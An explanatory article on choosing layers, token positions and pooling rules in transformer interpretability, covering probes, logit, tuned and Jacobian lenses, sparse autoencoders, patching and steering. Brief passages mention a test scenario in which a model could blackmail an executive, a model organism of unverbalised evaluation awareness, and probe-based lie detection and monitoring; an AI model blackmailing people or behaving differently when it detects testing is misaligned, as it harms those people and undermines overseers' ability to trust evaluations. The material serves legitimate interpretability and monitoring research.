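# Which layers, positions and tokens to study in interpretability

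## Activations as a grid of layers and token positions

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations turn its input into its output. Much of it concerns transformers, the network design behind current language models and many vision models. A transformer produces a vector of numbers for each piece of its input at each stage of processing, and these soon become too many to examine. A researcher who wants to know whether a language model represents a statement as false therefore has to choose which vectors to study. People often choose by rule of thumb, and a poor choice can make information look absent when it is there, as Dimofte, Bau and colleagues warn in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026).

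### From text to grid

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or special markers such as the one that opens a user's turn. Different models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. "The vector at the word Colosseum" could therefore refer to the vector at any of the four. A token's place in the sequence is its position.

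The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one position is an activation. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of three models that accept text, sound and images. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, Phi-4-Multimodal has 32 layers and vectors of 3,072 numbers, and MiniCPM-o-4.5 has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

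Two blocks inside each layer work on these vectors. The attention block brings in information from other positions. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position on its own. Both add their result to what is already there. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the activation at position $i$ after layer $l$, written $h_i^{(l)}$, is the sum

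$$h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Attention contributes $a$ and the MLP contributes $m$. Since layers only ever add, each position has in effect one running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. This is the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

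$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, h_j^{(l-1)}\, W$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to one and determine how much the head takes from each position $j$, while the learned matrix $W$ determines what it takes. The condition $j \le i$ is causal masking, which means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In a sentence that begins "The bank", the activations at "bank" are therefore the same whether a river or a cash machine comes next. If a prompt puts a question after a document, no activation in the document can reflect the question. A property of a whole sentence can be fully represented only at the sentence's last token or later.

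The activations for one text therefore form a grid. Here it is for a model with three layers and the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", assuming one token per word:

| | The | Eiffel | Tower | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | $h_1^{(3)}$ | $h_2^{(3)}$ | $h_3^{(3)}$ | $h_4^{(3)}$ | $h_5^{(3)}$ |
| Layer 2 | $h_1^{(2)}$ | $h_2^{(2)}$ | $h_3^{(2)}$ | $h_4^{(2)}$ | $h_5^{(2)}$ |
| Layer 1 | $h_1^{(1)}$ | $h_2^{(1)}$ | $h_3^{(1)}$ | $h_4^{(1)}$ | $h_5^{(1)}$ |

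Information moves upwards and to the right. The layer-2 activation at "Tower" depends on the layer-1 activations at "The", "Eiffel" and "Tower", but not on those at later tokens. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the residual stream at the bottom of a column encodes little more than the token's identity, and at the top a fixed matrix (the unembedding) turns it into scores for every possible next token. The model makes a prediction in every column, but when it writes text it uses only the one from the last column. It then appends the chosen token and runs again, so its reply adds columns to the grid.

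Each cell of the grid, one layer at one token position, is called a site. An 80-layer model reading 2,000 tokens has 160,000 sites. At 4,096 numbers per activation, that is about 655 million numbers for a single text. To search exhaustively for the best place to read a concept, researchers would have to train a separate classifier on labelled examples at every site, and repeat this for each new concept. Every study therefore examines only a sample of the sites.

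Sampling layers is easier than sampling positions because layer 20 is the same part of the model for every input, whereas position 37 in one text doesn't generally correspond to position 37 in another. A study that compares texts therefore needs a rule for matching positions, such as "the last token of the prompt" or "the last token of the person's name", and choosing that rule involves a guess about where the information is.

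### Site, component and pooling rule

Three things identify which part of a model a study examines, though papers do not always give all of them. The first is the site. The second is the component, which is either the whole activation at that site or only something within it or feeding into it. If the study uses more than one site, the third is the pooling rule that combines them.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), is the fullest guide to components. It defines a mediator as any part of the network that carries an effect from input to output, and compares the kinds researchers use by how finely each kind divides the network.

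Whole layers are the coarsest unit of study. There are only a few dozen, so even a slow method can cover them all, but each holds so much information that finding a concept there explains little about how the model encodes or uses it. A neuron, meaning a single coordinate of a vector, is a much finer unit. Neurons are still few enough to enumerate, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has 28 × 3,584, or about 100,000, at the outputs of its layers. However, one neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers alike. Attention heads are fewer than neurons and show how information moves between positions, though a single head usually serves several functions as well.

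Directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates, are finer still because they can match one human concept far better than any single coordinate does. A subspace is a set of such directions taken together. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers have to find them by fitting an extra component, which may pick up structure that the model itself does not use. Mueller and colleagues advise choosing a unit to suit the goal. Whole layers may be enough for locating or editing a behaviour, but explaining one requires a finer unit.

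Position deserves separate treatment because replacing a whole layer's output is uninformative. As the survey also points out, all the information in the model has to pass through each layer. If a layer's output at every position is replaced with its output for a different input, the model behaves exactly as if it had received that other input. Replacing the output at only one position is informative because the rest of the grid still carries the original input.

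Pooling rules come in where the relevant positions are several or unknown. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) gives a clean definition of the commonest one. For each text $x$, a rule fixed in advance picks out a set of positions $M_x$, such as the whole reply or a window around some event, and the study averages the activations over that set at one layer:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell}(x) = \frac{1}{|M_x|} \sum_{t \in M_x} a_{\ell,t}(x)$$

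The formula separates the choice of positions from the choice of how to combine them, which a phrase like "mean activation at layer 20" merges. One can also score each position first and then combine the scores. With a linear score and a mean, the order makes no difference, since the average of the scores equals the score of the average. With a maximum, the order matters. The mean and the maximum can also give very different results, because a mean over 200 positions gives each position a weight of 1/200, whereas the maximum of the scores can depend on a single token.

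Layer and position need not matter equally. Dimofte and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from a language model's written reasoning to predict its next move as it steered a figure through a small maze. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. At every layer, accuracy was 0.12 to 0.16 higher on tokens picked by their selection method than on randomly chosen tokens, where guessing among the four moves would score 0.25. In this one task, a sweep over layers at badly chosen positions would have missed most of the possible improvement in accuracy.

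What follows mostly takes the component as given, usually the whole residual vector or a direction in it, and concentrates on sites and pooling.

### The tools

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that predicts a property from a model's activations. The researcher trains it on labeled examples, such as true and false statements, and tests it on new ones. If it predicts the new labels well, the property can be recovered from the activations, but the model may not use it.

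A lens is a fixed map from an activation at some layer to scores over the model's vocabulary. It needs no labels and gives the reader a ranked list of words. The logit lens, the oldest, applies the model's final unembedding step directly to the activation. The Jacobian lens first corrects for the average effect of the later layers.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers don't have to choose which concepts to look for in advance, but a person or another model must interpret each feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that the dictionary can also have gaps in unpredictable places.

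Activation patching changes an activation instead of reading it. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one site with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer. Steering, a related technique, adds a vector representing a concept to the activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour toward that concept.

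The newest tools describe activations in text or answer questions about them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), studied by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, is a pair of models. One writes a text description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the oracle a prompt containing the layer number, placeholder tokens where they insert the activations, and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive.

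Both kinds of tool produce fluent text that can be wrong. NLA descriptions sometimes get details of the input wrong, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the faults of current oracles. The paper also notes that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case the researcher learns nothing they couldn't have learned by reading the text.

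Training these tools also involves choosing layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained each NLA on activations from a single middle-to-late layer. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model, then ran their main tests at 50%.

### Scoring a detector

Probes and similar detectors give each case a score. Studies usually use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well these scores separate the cases the detector should flag (the positives) from the rest (the negatives). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half.

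Suppose a lie detector gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four honest answers the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie at 0.9 scores higher than all four honest answers, and the other two lies each score higher than every honest answer except the one at 0.7. The lie therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score honest answers higher than lies.

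AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm or on how rare positives are. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, a detector with a very good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

### Three questions about a site

A probe can show that information is present at a site, but not whether the model uses it there or whether intervening there would change the model's behaviour. Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream at a position tends to stay there until something cancels it, so a probe can succeed many layers after the model last used the information. Suppose attention has already copied a fact from "Tower" to the end of the prompt, and no later layer reads it from "Tower" again. A probe at "Tower" in those later layers still finds the fact, but changing it there no longer affects the answer.

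Probes and lenses test whether information is present in an activation, while patching tests whether the model uses it. Using a method closely related to patching, Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts in GPT-2 XL largely to the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. However, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the quantity that patching estimates also contains interaction effects, so it cannot simply be attributed to the one component that the experimenter replaced.

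The best evidence here that a layer can be good for reading a concept but poor for changing the model's output comes from steering. Wang and colleagues found that emotion probes trained on sound or images carried over best to text at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the last layer. They then added a direction for joy at that layer while the model wrote, and used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that the text was joyful. On average, this probability rose by 0.021, compared with 0.019 for a random direction of the same size. Adding the joy direction at layer 18 instead raised it by 0.152, and adding it at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.549.

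The paper's headline figure, a 26-fold gap, compares those four layers with a single layer. The comparison between single layers is much weaker, since the confidence interval for layer 18 just includes zero. A last layer is also an extreme case, because no later layer can act on the change. The result from all three models is more persuasive. The best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100% of the way up, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%. In MiniCPM-o-4.5 the order was reversed, with the best layer for probing below the best layer for steering.

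*Stories in Space* (2026) reports a similar failure at a much lower layer. Steering at layer 9, where probes worked about as well as at any other layer, did not change the model's behaviour. The change to the activations was visible at layer 9 but faded within a few layers, which the paper attributes to the model repairing itself. Steering across a range of layers did affect the output. So a successful probe or a failed intervention at one layer is only weak evidence about whether the model uses the information there.

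## How the readable concepts change from layer to layer

Reading the same token at different layers can give different concepts. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" after being told to work out 3² − 2 silently as it wrote. The researchers applied a lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". The top words included "arithmetic" and "math" at the lower readable layers, then "nine" and later "seven" at higher layers. In the last few layers, they included "edly", the token the model was about to write. Reading only the top layer would suggest that the model was just copying.

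In the usual picture, early layers represent token identity, middle layers represent abstract content, and late layers represent the coming output. How clearly this pattern shows depends a good deal on the tool, because the oldest lenses missed content in much of the network.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020, reads an intermediate activation with the model's final unembedding. This works only if the model uses the same direction for a concept at that layer as it does at the end. That is roughly true in late layers, since each layer only adds to the residual stream. In earlier layers the directions differ, and the readout turns to noise. On one question that Sonnet 4.5 answered by going from Mars to red, the logit lens gave both words in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, with layers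 numbered on a scale from 0 to 100. Anyone who took those fragments at face value would have concluded that the lower half of the model held nothing relevant.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) describes the remedy that Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, the tuned lens. It learns a separate linear map and constant offset for each layer, trained to bring the readout closer to the model's final prediction. This deals with the changing directions, but a lens trained to predict the output will show the output as early as it can. On the Mars question, it gave "red" from layer 38 onward, displacing "Mars". Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's linear map was close to the identity, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from the offset, which is the same for every input. So the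 tuned lens can predict well at an early layer while revealing almost nothing about the activation.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a causal question. If one nudges an activation slightly, which words does the model become more likely to produce, either now or later in the text? A nudge at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes up through the remaining layers and, through attention, reaches later positions too. For a small enough nudge the effect on the final layer at position $s$ is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues compute many of these matrices and average them:

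$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\; t,\; s \ge t}\; \frac{\partial h_s^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(\ell)}}$$

Here $L$ is the final layer. The average runs over starting positions $t$, over every position $s$ from the starting one onward, and over 1,000 passages $p$ of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining text. It yields one square matrix per layer, which then stays fixed. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by that matrix, applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$, and sorts the vocabulary by score:

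$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one task. For example, strengthening an activation that carries the concept France makes "Paris" more likely in a question about capitals and "euro" more likely in a question about currencies. Over a thousand unrelated passages, such effects mostly disappear from the average, while a general tendency to say "France" remains because it recurs across passages.

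Including later positions brings in concepts that the model represents but is unlikely to output next. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan. The model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is an unlikely next word. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position beat the logit lens only slightly in the original paper's tests, so most of the measured gain comes from the later positions.

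Nanda also explains why a derivative works better than the tuned lens's regression. Regression learns whatever tends to accompany a concept by the end of the network, including conclusions that only later layers compute. The derivative measures the effect of a nudge too small to trigger that later computation, so the J-lens stays closer to what the activation already contains.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The researchers counted a concept as recovered if it ranked among a lens's top words at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions and large on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. On the multi-step questions, removing J-lens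 directions also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens directions.

Replacing one concept with another makes its causal role easier to see. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a prompt that asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the lens partway through the network, and the model answers 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

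The lens can name only concepts that have a single-token name. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an executive, the lens gave "black", the first piece of "blackmail", and on a question that depended on photosynthesis it gave "phot". A reader has to guess the rest, and a concept with no obvious one-token name may not appear. The paper also reports that some readouts within the usable layers make no sense to a human reader.

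### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens at 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so that a layer number reads as a percentage of depth. They divide the model into a "sensory" band up to about layer 38, a "workspace" from there to about layer 92, and a "motor" band above it. The middle name comes from global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness in which a small set of contents becomes available to many brain processes at once. Five measurements on the lens support the division:

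| Measurement | First third | Middle band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the lens's geometry between layers | One block of similar layers | A second, long block | A third, small block |
| Top lens words include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Steep jump |
| Excess kurtosis (how far a few words stand out) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Same top word at nearby positions | About as often as chance | Far above chance | Falls back towards chance |
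| Share of the available dimensions that the lens directions use | Small | Most | Rises again |

The first row uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among all the words' directions at one layer with the pattern at another. The kurtosis row helps separate content from noise, since a readout in which no word stands out is probably meaningless. Persistence across positions suggests abstract content, because a topic lasts for many tokens, whereas information about the current or next token changes at every step.

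The lower boundary is fairly convincing because several seemingly independent changes coincide near layer 38. The evidence for the upper boundary is weaker and consists largely of the jump in next-token accuracy. The paper acknowledges that this boundary was chosen somewhat after the fact, without a principled definition of what separates a workspace representation from a motor one. The sampled layers are about four percentage points apart, so neither boundary can be located more precisely than that, and the transitions look sharper than they are.

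All five measurements depend on the J-lens, however, and a lens that failed in early layers could produce a similar table, so the researchers also ran a test that does not use it. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the blank with a blend of two country names' input vectors, varying the proportions from all one to all the other. They then measured where the activation lay on the line between the two pure cases. In early layers it moved smoothly as the proportions changed, but from about layer 38 it stayed near one country until the blend reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other.

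Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, had asked for a test of this kind. According to Dehaene and colleagues, the paper did not yet include the experiment when they wrote their first draft, which objected that no one had shown such all-or-none entry. The result is good evidence that something in the model changes near layer 38, though it covers only 16 pairs of country names. When the country was unambiguous, its name began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers, so the result doesn't show that the earlier layers are empty.

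Nanda's team repeated the layer comparison on Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.6 27B and found similar but less distinct blocks. The middle band looked like two or three overlapping bands, for a total of four or five. Nanda accepts that models have a shared space for intermediate results but doubts that every structural detail holds across models. Gurnee and colleagues also mention more gradual transitions and sub-blocks in some models. The evidence is therefore stronger for the order of the bands than for their number or exact edges.

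### Whether the early layers are empty

Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the noise in the first third of the layers comes from the model or from the lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) gives a reason to suspect the lens. The Jacobians for different prompts are similar near the final layer, but across tens of layers they point in different directions, so averaging them cancels much of the signal. In Qwen3.6-27B, the top word after applying the averaged matrix across 39 layers matched the model's actual output only 2% of the time.

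At that distance, the lens could still recover the concept Italy from a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, because a few directions behave consistently enough across prompts to survive the averaging. But noise grows with distance, so a concept can seem to strengthen in later layers only because the lens has less distance to cover.

Wang and Reid's clearest example is Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the end of the fourth pass gave only punctuation throughout the first three. When they fitted lenses aimed at the end of each pass, they found meaningful content from the second pass onward. This proves that a J-lens can miss meaningful content. It does not imply that Sonnet's early layers contain hidden concepts, because training forces Ouro, unlike ordinary models, to turn its activations into something close to a prediction at the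 end of every pass.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that J-lens directions favour features that grow across layers, stay coherent at later positions and behave alike in different contexts. The paper tests this claim on open models. On this account, the J-lens would tend to miss a concept that early layers compute and quickly use up.

Probes give more direct evidence that the early layers hold a lot of information, though of a simpler kind. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained classifiers at every layer of 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, on text in six languages. Some classifiers predicted a word's lemma, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share, and others predicted its inflection, such as past tense or plural. When a word covered several tokens, Li and Subramani probed the last one.

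A linear classifier identified the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but its accuracy fell with depth. The drop was steepest for Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25, while Russian fell only to between 0.6 and 0.8. Accuracy on inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at nearly every layer, with Turkish slightly lower. A researcher could therefore read tense from almost any layer of these models, but the lemma is easiest to read in the first layers.

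Li and Subramani also trained the classifiers on a control task that gave each word an arbitrary label. The inflection classifiers scored higher on the real task than on the control, by 0.4 to 0.6 in most languages, but the lemma classifiers did no better on the real task. The lemma classifiers' high scores in early layers therefore show that the activation identifies the word, not that the model groups words by dictionary form. A probe on the input embeddings might also identify the word.

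The paper also claims that later layers encode the lemma more nonlinearly, but this is less well supported. In English, a small neural network lost less accuracy with depth than the linear classifier did, but in the comparison across languages, the linear classifier beat the network by 0.2 to 0.5.

### Features that appear at one layer and vanish at the next

If layers only add to the residual stream, one might expect a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Lawson and colleagues expected this too. They trained a single SAE on activations from every layer at once, mostly in Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so that the same feature could be followed up the network. For feature $j$ at token $t$, they calculated what share of its total activation fell at each layer:

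$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

Here $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the strength of feature $j$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer and grows as the activity spreads out across layers.

Across 10 million tokens, a typical feature was active at many layers. The variance in the layer where it was active was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together. At any single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of that feature's variance across all the tokens. So a feature might be active at layer 4 for one token and layer 9 for another, but it rarely stayed active from layer 4 to layer 9 for the same token.

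The changing directions that cause problems for the logit lens could explain this, so Lawson and colleagues repeated the analysis after passing the activations through tuned-lens maps. Features then spread over somewhat more layers at a single token, but the overall pattern was the same. The SAE's design could also be a reason, because it keeps only the 32 strongest features of each activation. A feature can disappear because others have become stronger than it, even if its direction is still present. Features also stayed active across more layers in the larger models, so it is unclear how far the result applies to models hundreds of times bigger.

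This finding is consistent with probes succeeding at layer after layer, because researchers train a new probe for each layer, so the probes can follow information as its direction changes. An SAE feature, by contrast, has one fixed direction. A feature's best layer may vary from token to token, so a search that uses an SAE trained at one layer will miss some of the feature's appearances.

### Testing the advice to use a middle layer

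Many researchers study a layer near the middle of the model, which is a sound alternative to the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the activations of each layer to represent whole texts in 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks. They tested several transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

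They attribute this to a balance in the middle layers, which have discarded low-level detail but have not yet specialised in predicting the next token. They measured a marked dip in the variety of the representations at mid-depth in models that predict text from left to right, and a smaller change in BERT, which fills in missing words.

The comparison slightly overstates the rule's benefit, because it compares the last layer with whichever intermediate layer scored best. A researcher who fixes one middle layer in advance would gain less. The tasks also measure how well a layer summarizes a text in general, and the best layer for that may not be the best layer for finding a particular concept.

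The exact layer hardly matters for some concepts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares its chosen layers with the best ones in a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model, for truthfulness, sentiment and a concept based on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The largest gap in AUROC was 0.006. On PopQA, every tested layer from three-eighths of the way through the model onward came within 0.01 of the maximum in LLaMA and Qwen, and within 0.03 in Gemma. When AUROC varies this little between layers, a middle or late layer is a safe choice.

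The rule does worse across a wide range of facts. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) studies linear maps that take a model from a subject to a related object, for instance from a musician to an instrument. Layer 17, about halfway up, worked best for 15 of 28 relations. The best layers for the other 13 were 5, 11, 14, 20 and 23. The paper uses layer 17 for all 28 and leaves measuring how much this worsens the results to future work. If many layers work about equally well for those relations too, the effect may be small.

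A middle layer is the wrong layer for reading the exact input word or the next output token. It isn't reliably the best layer for emotion either, as Wang and colleagues showed with their widely scattered probing results.

Comparing layers also requires a common scale, because activations grow longer as layers add to them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) measured how far the activations for 20 prompts extended along one direction in a 28-layer model. The average rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27, but most of the growth in the upper half came from longer vectors. When divided by the typical activation length at each layer, the average rose from 0.19 at layer 8 to 0.42 at layer 16 and was still 0.42 at layer 24. Layer numbers also need care, because this paper's layer 24 is the output of the block it numbers 23.

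### Whether relative depth carries over between models

Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often convert a layer to a percentage of depth before applying it to another model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with the J-lens. It takes the 38–92% band from Sonnet 4.5, maps it onto the 63 layers for which it has a lens, and averages the readouts over layers 24 to 58. These layers were chosen without looking at the paper's labels, so they could not have been picked for giving a good score. However, this method assumes that the other model's bands have the same edges as Sonnet 4.5's.

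The broad division between early and late layers also seems to hold in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a visible difference between them even with a lens fitted on a single prompt. A lens fitted on 100 prompts showed nearly the same pattern as one fitted on 1,000, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of the fitting text.

Models can still differ in geometry at the same relative depth. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares J-lens directions in 23 models from five families. At 87% of depth, agreement between families grew with model size, with most of the increase below about a billion parameters, but the Gemma-3 models agreed less with the others at every size. Li and Subramani report a starker contrast between Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which both have 32 layers and vectors of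 4,096 numbers. In the middle layer, a single direction accounted for at least 90% of the variation among activations in Pythia, while reaching that share in Llama took 2,051 directions. Inflection probes still worked well in both models, so probes trained on each model can work despite a large difference in geometry.

Moving a probe from one model to another is a harder test. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) transferred probes for five safety concepts from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, after learning an alignment between the two models and without using labels for Mistral. These are the average AUROC values for each pair of depths:

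| Depth in Qwen-7B | 25% in Mistral | 50% in Mistral | 75% in Mistral | 100% in Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.629 | 0.593 | 0.626 | 0.606 |
| 50% | 0.857 | 0.855 | 0.876 | 0.851 |
| 75% | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.867 | 0.839 |
| 100% | 0.905 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.923 |

For probes transferred from Qwen-7B to Mistral, the depth in Qwen made a large difference to the score and the depth in Mistral made very little. Matching the depths did not give the best scores. A quarter of the way up Mistral, a probe from Qwen's last layer scored 0.905, while a probe from the matching depth scored 0.629. The pattern was different for transfer to the larger Qwen-14B, where the best pair was the two middle layers, at 0.929, and a probe from a quarter of the way up Qwen-7B dropped to 0.633 at the last layer of the larger model.

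A percentage of depth is therefore a reasonable place to start searching in a new model, but it doesn't replace the search. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests both matched depths and joining the activations from all layers into one representation, which avoids having to choose a layer.

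## Punctuation, line breaks and chat markers that summarise earlier text

A comma means almost nothing by itself, but attention lets its activation hold the sentiment of the whole clause before it. For example, to continue the following prompt with "nervous" and not "excited", the model has to bring John's dislike of parties to the last token: "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible. Mary loves parties, and joins them whenever possible. One day, they were invited to a grand gala. John feels very".

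There are two routes. An attention head at the last token can attend straight to "hates" and copy the sentiment from there. Alternatively, a head at the comma does this first, at some layer $l$, and adds the result to the comma's residual stream. In a later layer, a head at the last token attends to the comma. Leaving aside normalisation and the MLP blocks, the last token then receives

$$\alpha'\,\alpha\; h_{\text{hates}}^{(l-1)}\, W\, W'$$

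where $\alpha$ and $W$ are the attention weight and matrix of the head that writes to the comma, and $\alpha'$ and $W'$ are those of the head that reads from it. Once the comma has its copy, patching only "hates" in a later layer will understate how much the answer depends on that word.

A token that holds information gathered in this way is called a summary token. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to expect summary tokens at the ends of sentences. First, a model often needs information about a whole sentence, so having it in one place helps. Second, causal masking makes the full stop the first position that can draw on every word of the sentence.

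### The 2023 study of sentiment

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed study of this copying, and it used models that are tiny by today's standards. It began with GPT-2 small and short film reviews. Each review described the film with an adjective such as "incredible" or "horrible", added a matching verb such as "enjoyed" or "hated", and ended with the unfinished sentence "This movie is". The researchers traced the model's prediction to nine attention heads. Some copied sentiment directly from the adjective and the verb to the last token. Others copied it to the final "movie", which has no sentiment of its own, and later heads read it from there.

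They then gave stories like the one about John to Pythia-2.8B, the smallest model that could complete them correctly. The heads that carried the preference forward attended mainly to the comma after the relevant clause and less to the clause's words. These heads wrote to the repeated name and to "feels", and later heads read from those tokens, so the model could copy the information several times before it reached the end of the prompt.

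Heavy attention to a comma is weak evidence by itself, since delimiters can also act as attention sinks, which attract attention whatever they mean. Tigges and colleagues therefore patched the vectors that attention heads take from each position, replacing them with vectors from a story with the opposite preferences. A model could respond to altered commas by attending elsewhere. To prevent this, the researchers froze the attention patterns, which means that every weight $\alpha$ kept its value from the original run and only the content that the heads read could change. They measured the effect on the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous":

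| Patched positions | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Whole phrases, including the commas | −75% |
| Words before the commas, with the commas unchanged | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas mattered as much as the words before them, and the two separate effects add up to their joint effect, so excluding punctuation from this experiment would have missed half of it. However, because attention was frozen, the experiment measures how much the commas matter if the model keeps attending to them as before. With attention unfrozen, the model might partly compensate by attending more to the words.

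The balance also shifted towards punctuation as more text followed it. The researchers ended each preference phrase with a full stop and inserted irrelevant text after it, such as a sentence about John's red hat. The effect of patching the full stops, divided by the effect of patching the phrases, rose from 0.29 with no inserted tokens to 0.63 with 10, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may matter more as contexts grow longer, though 22 tokens is a short distance to extrapolate from. The ratio of 0.29 is far below the nearly equal split for commas, so the prompt's wording and punctuation seem to matter too.

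A test on natural text used film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62%, and removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%, so the commas account for nearly half the loss in accuracy. The gap between the model's scores for the two labels shrank by 71% when the direction was removed everywhere and by 18% when it was removed only at the commas, which puts the commas' share at about a quarter. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average one did about the same damage as removing only the sentiment direction there, so sentiment was probably most of what the commas contributed to this task.

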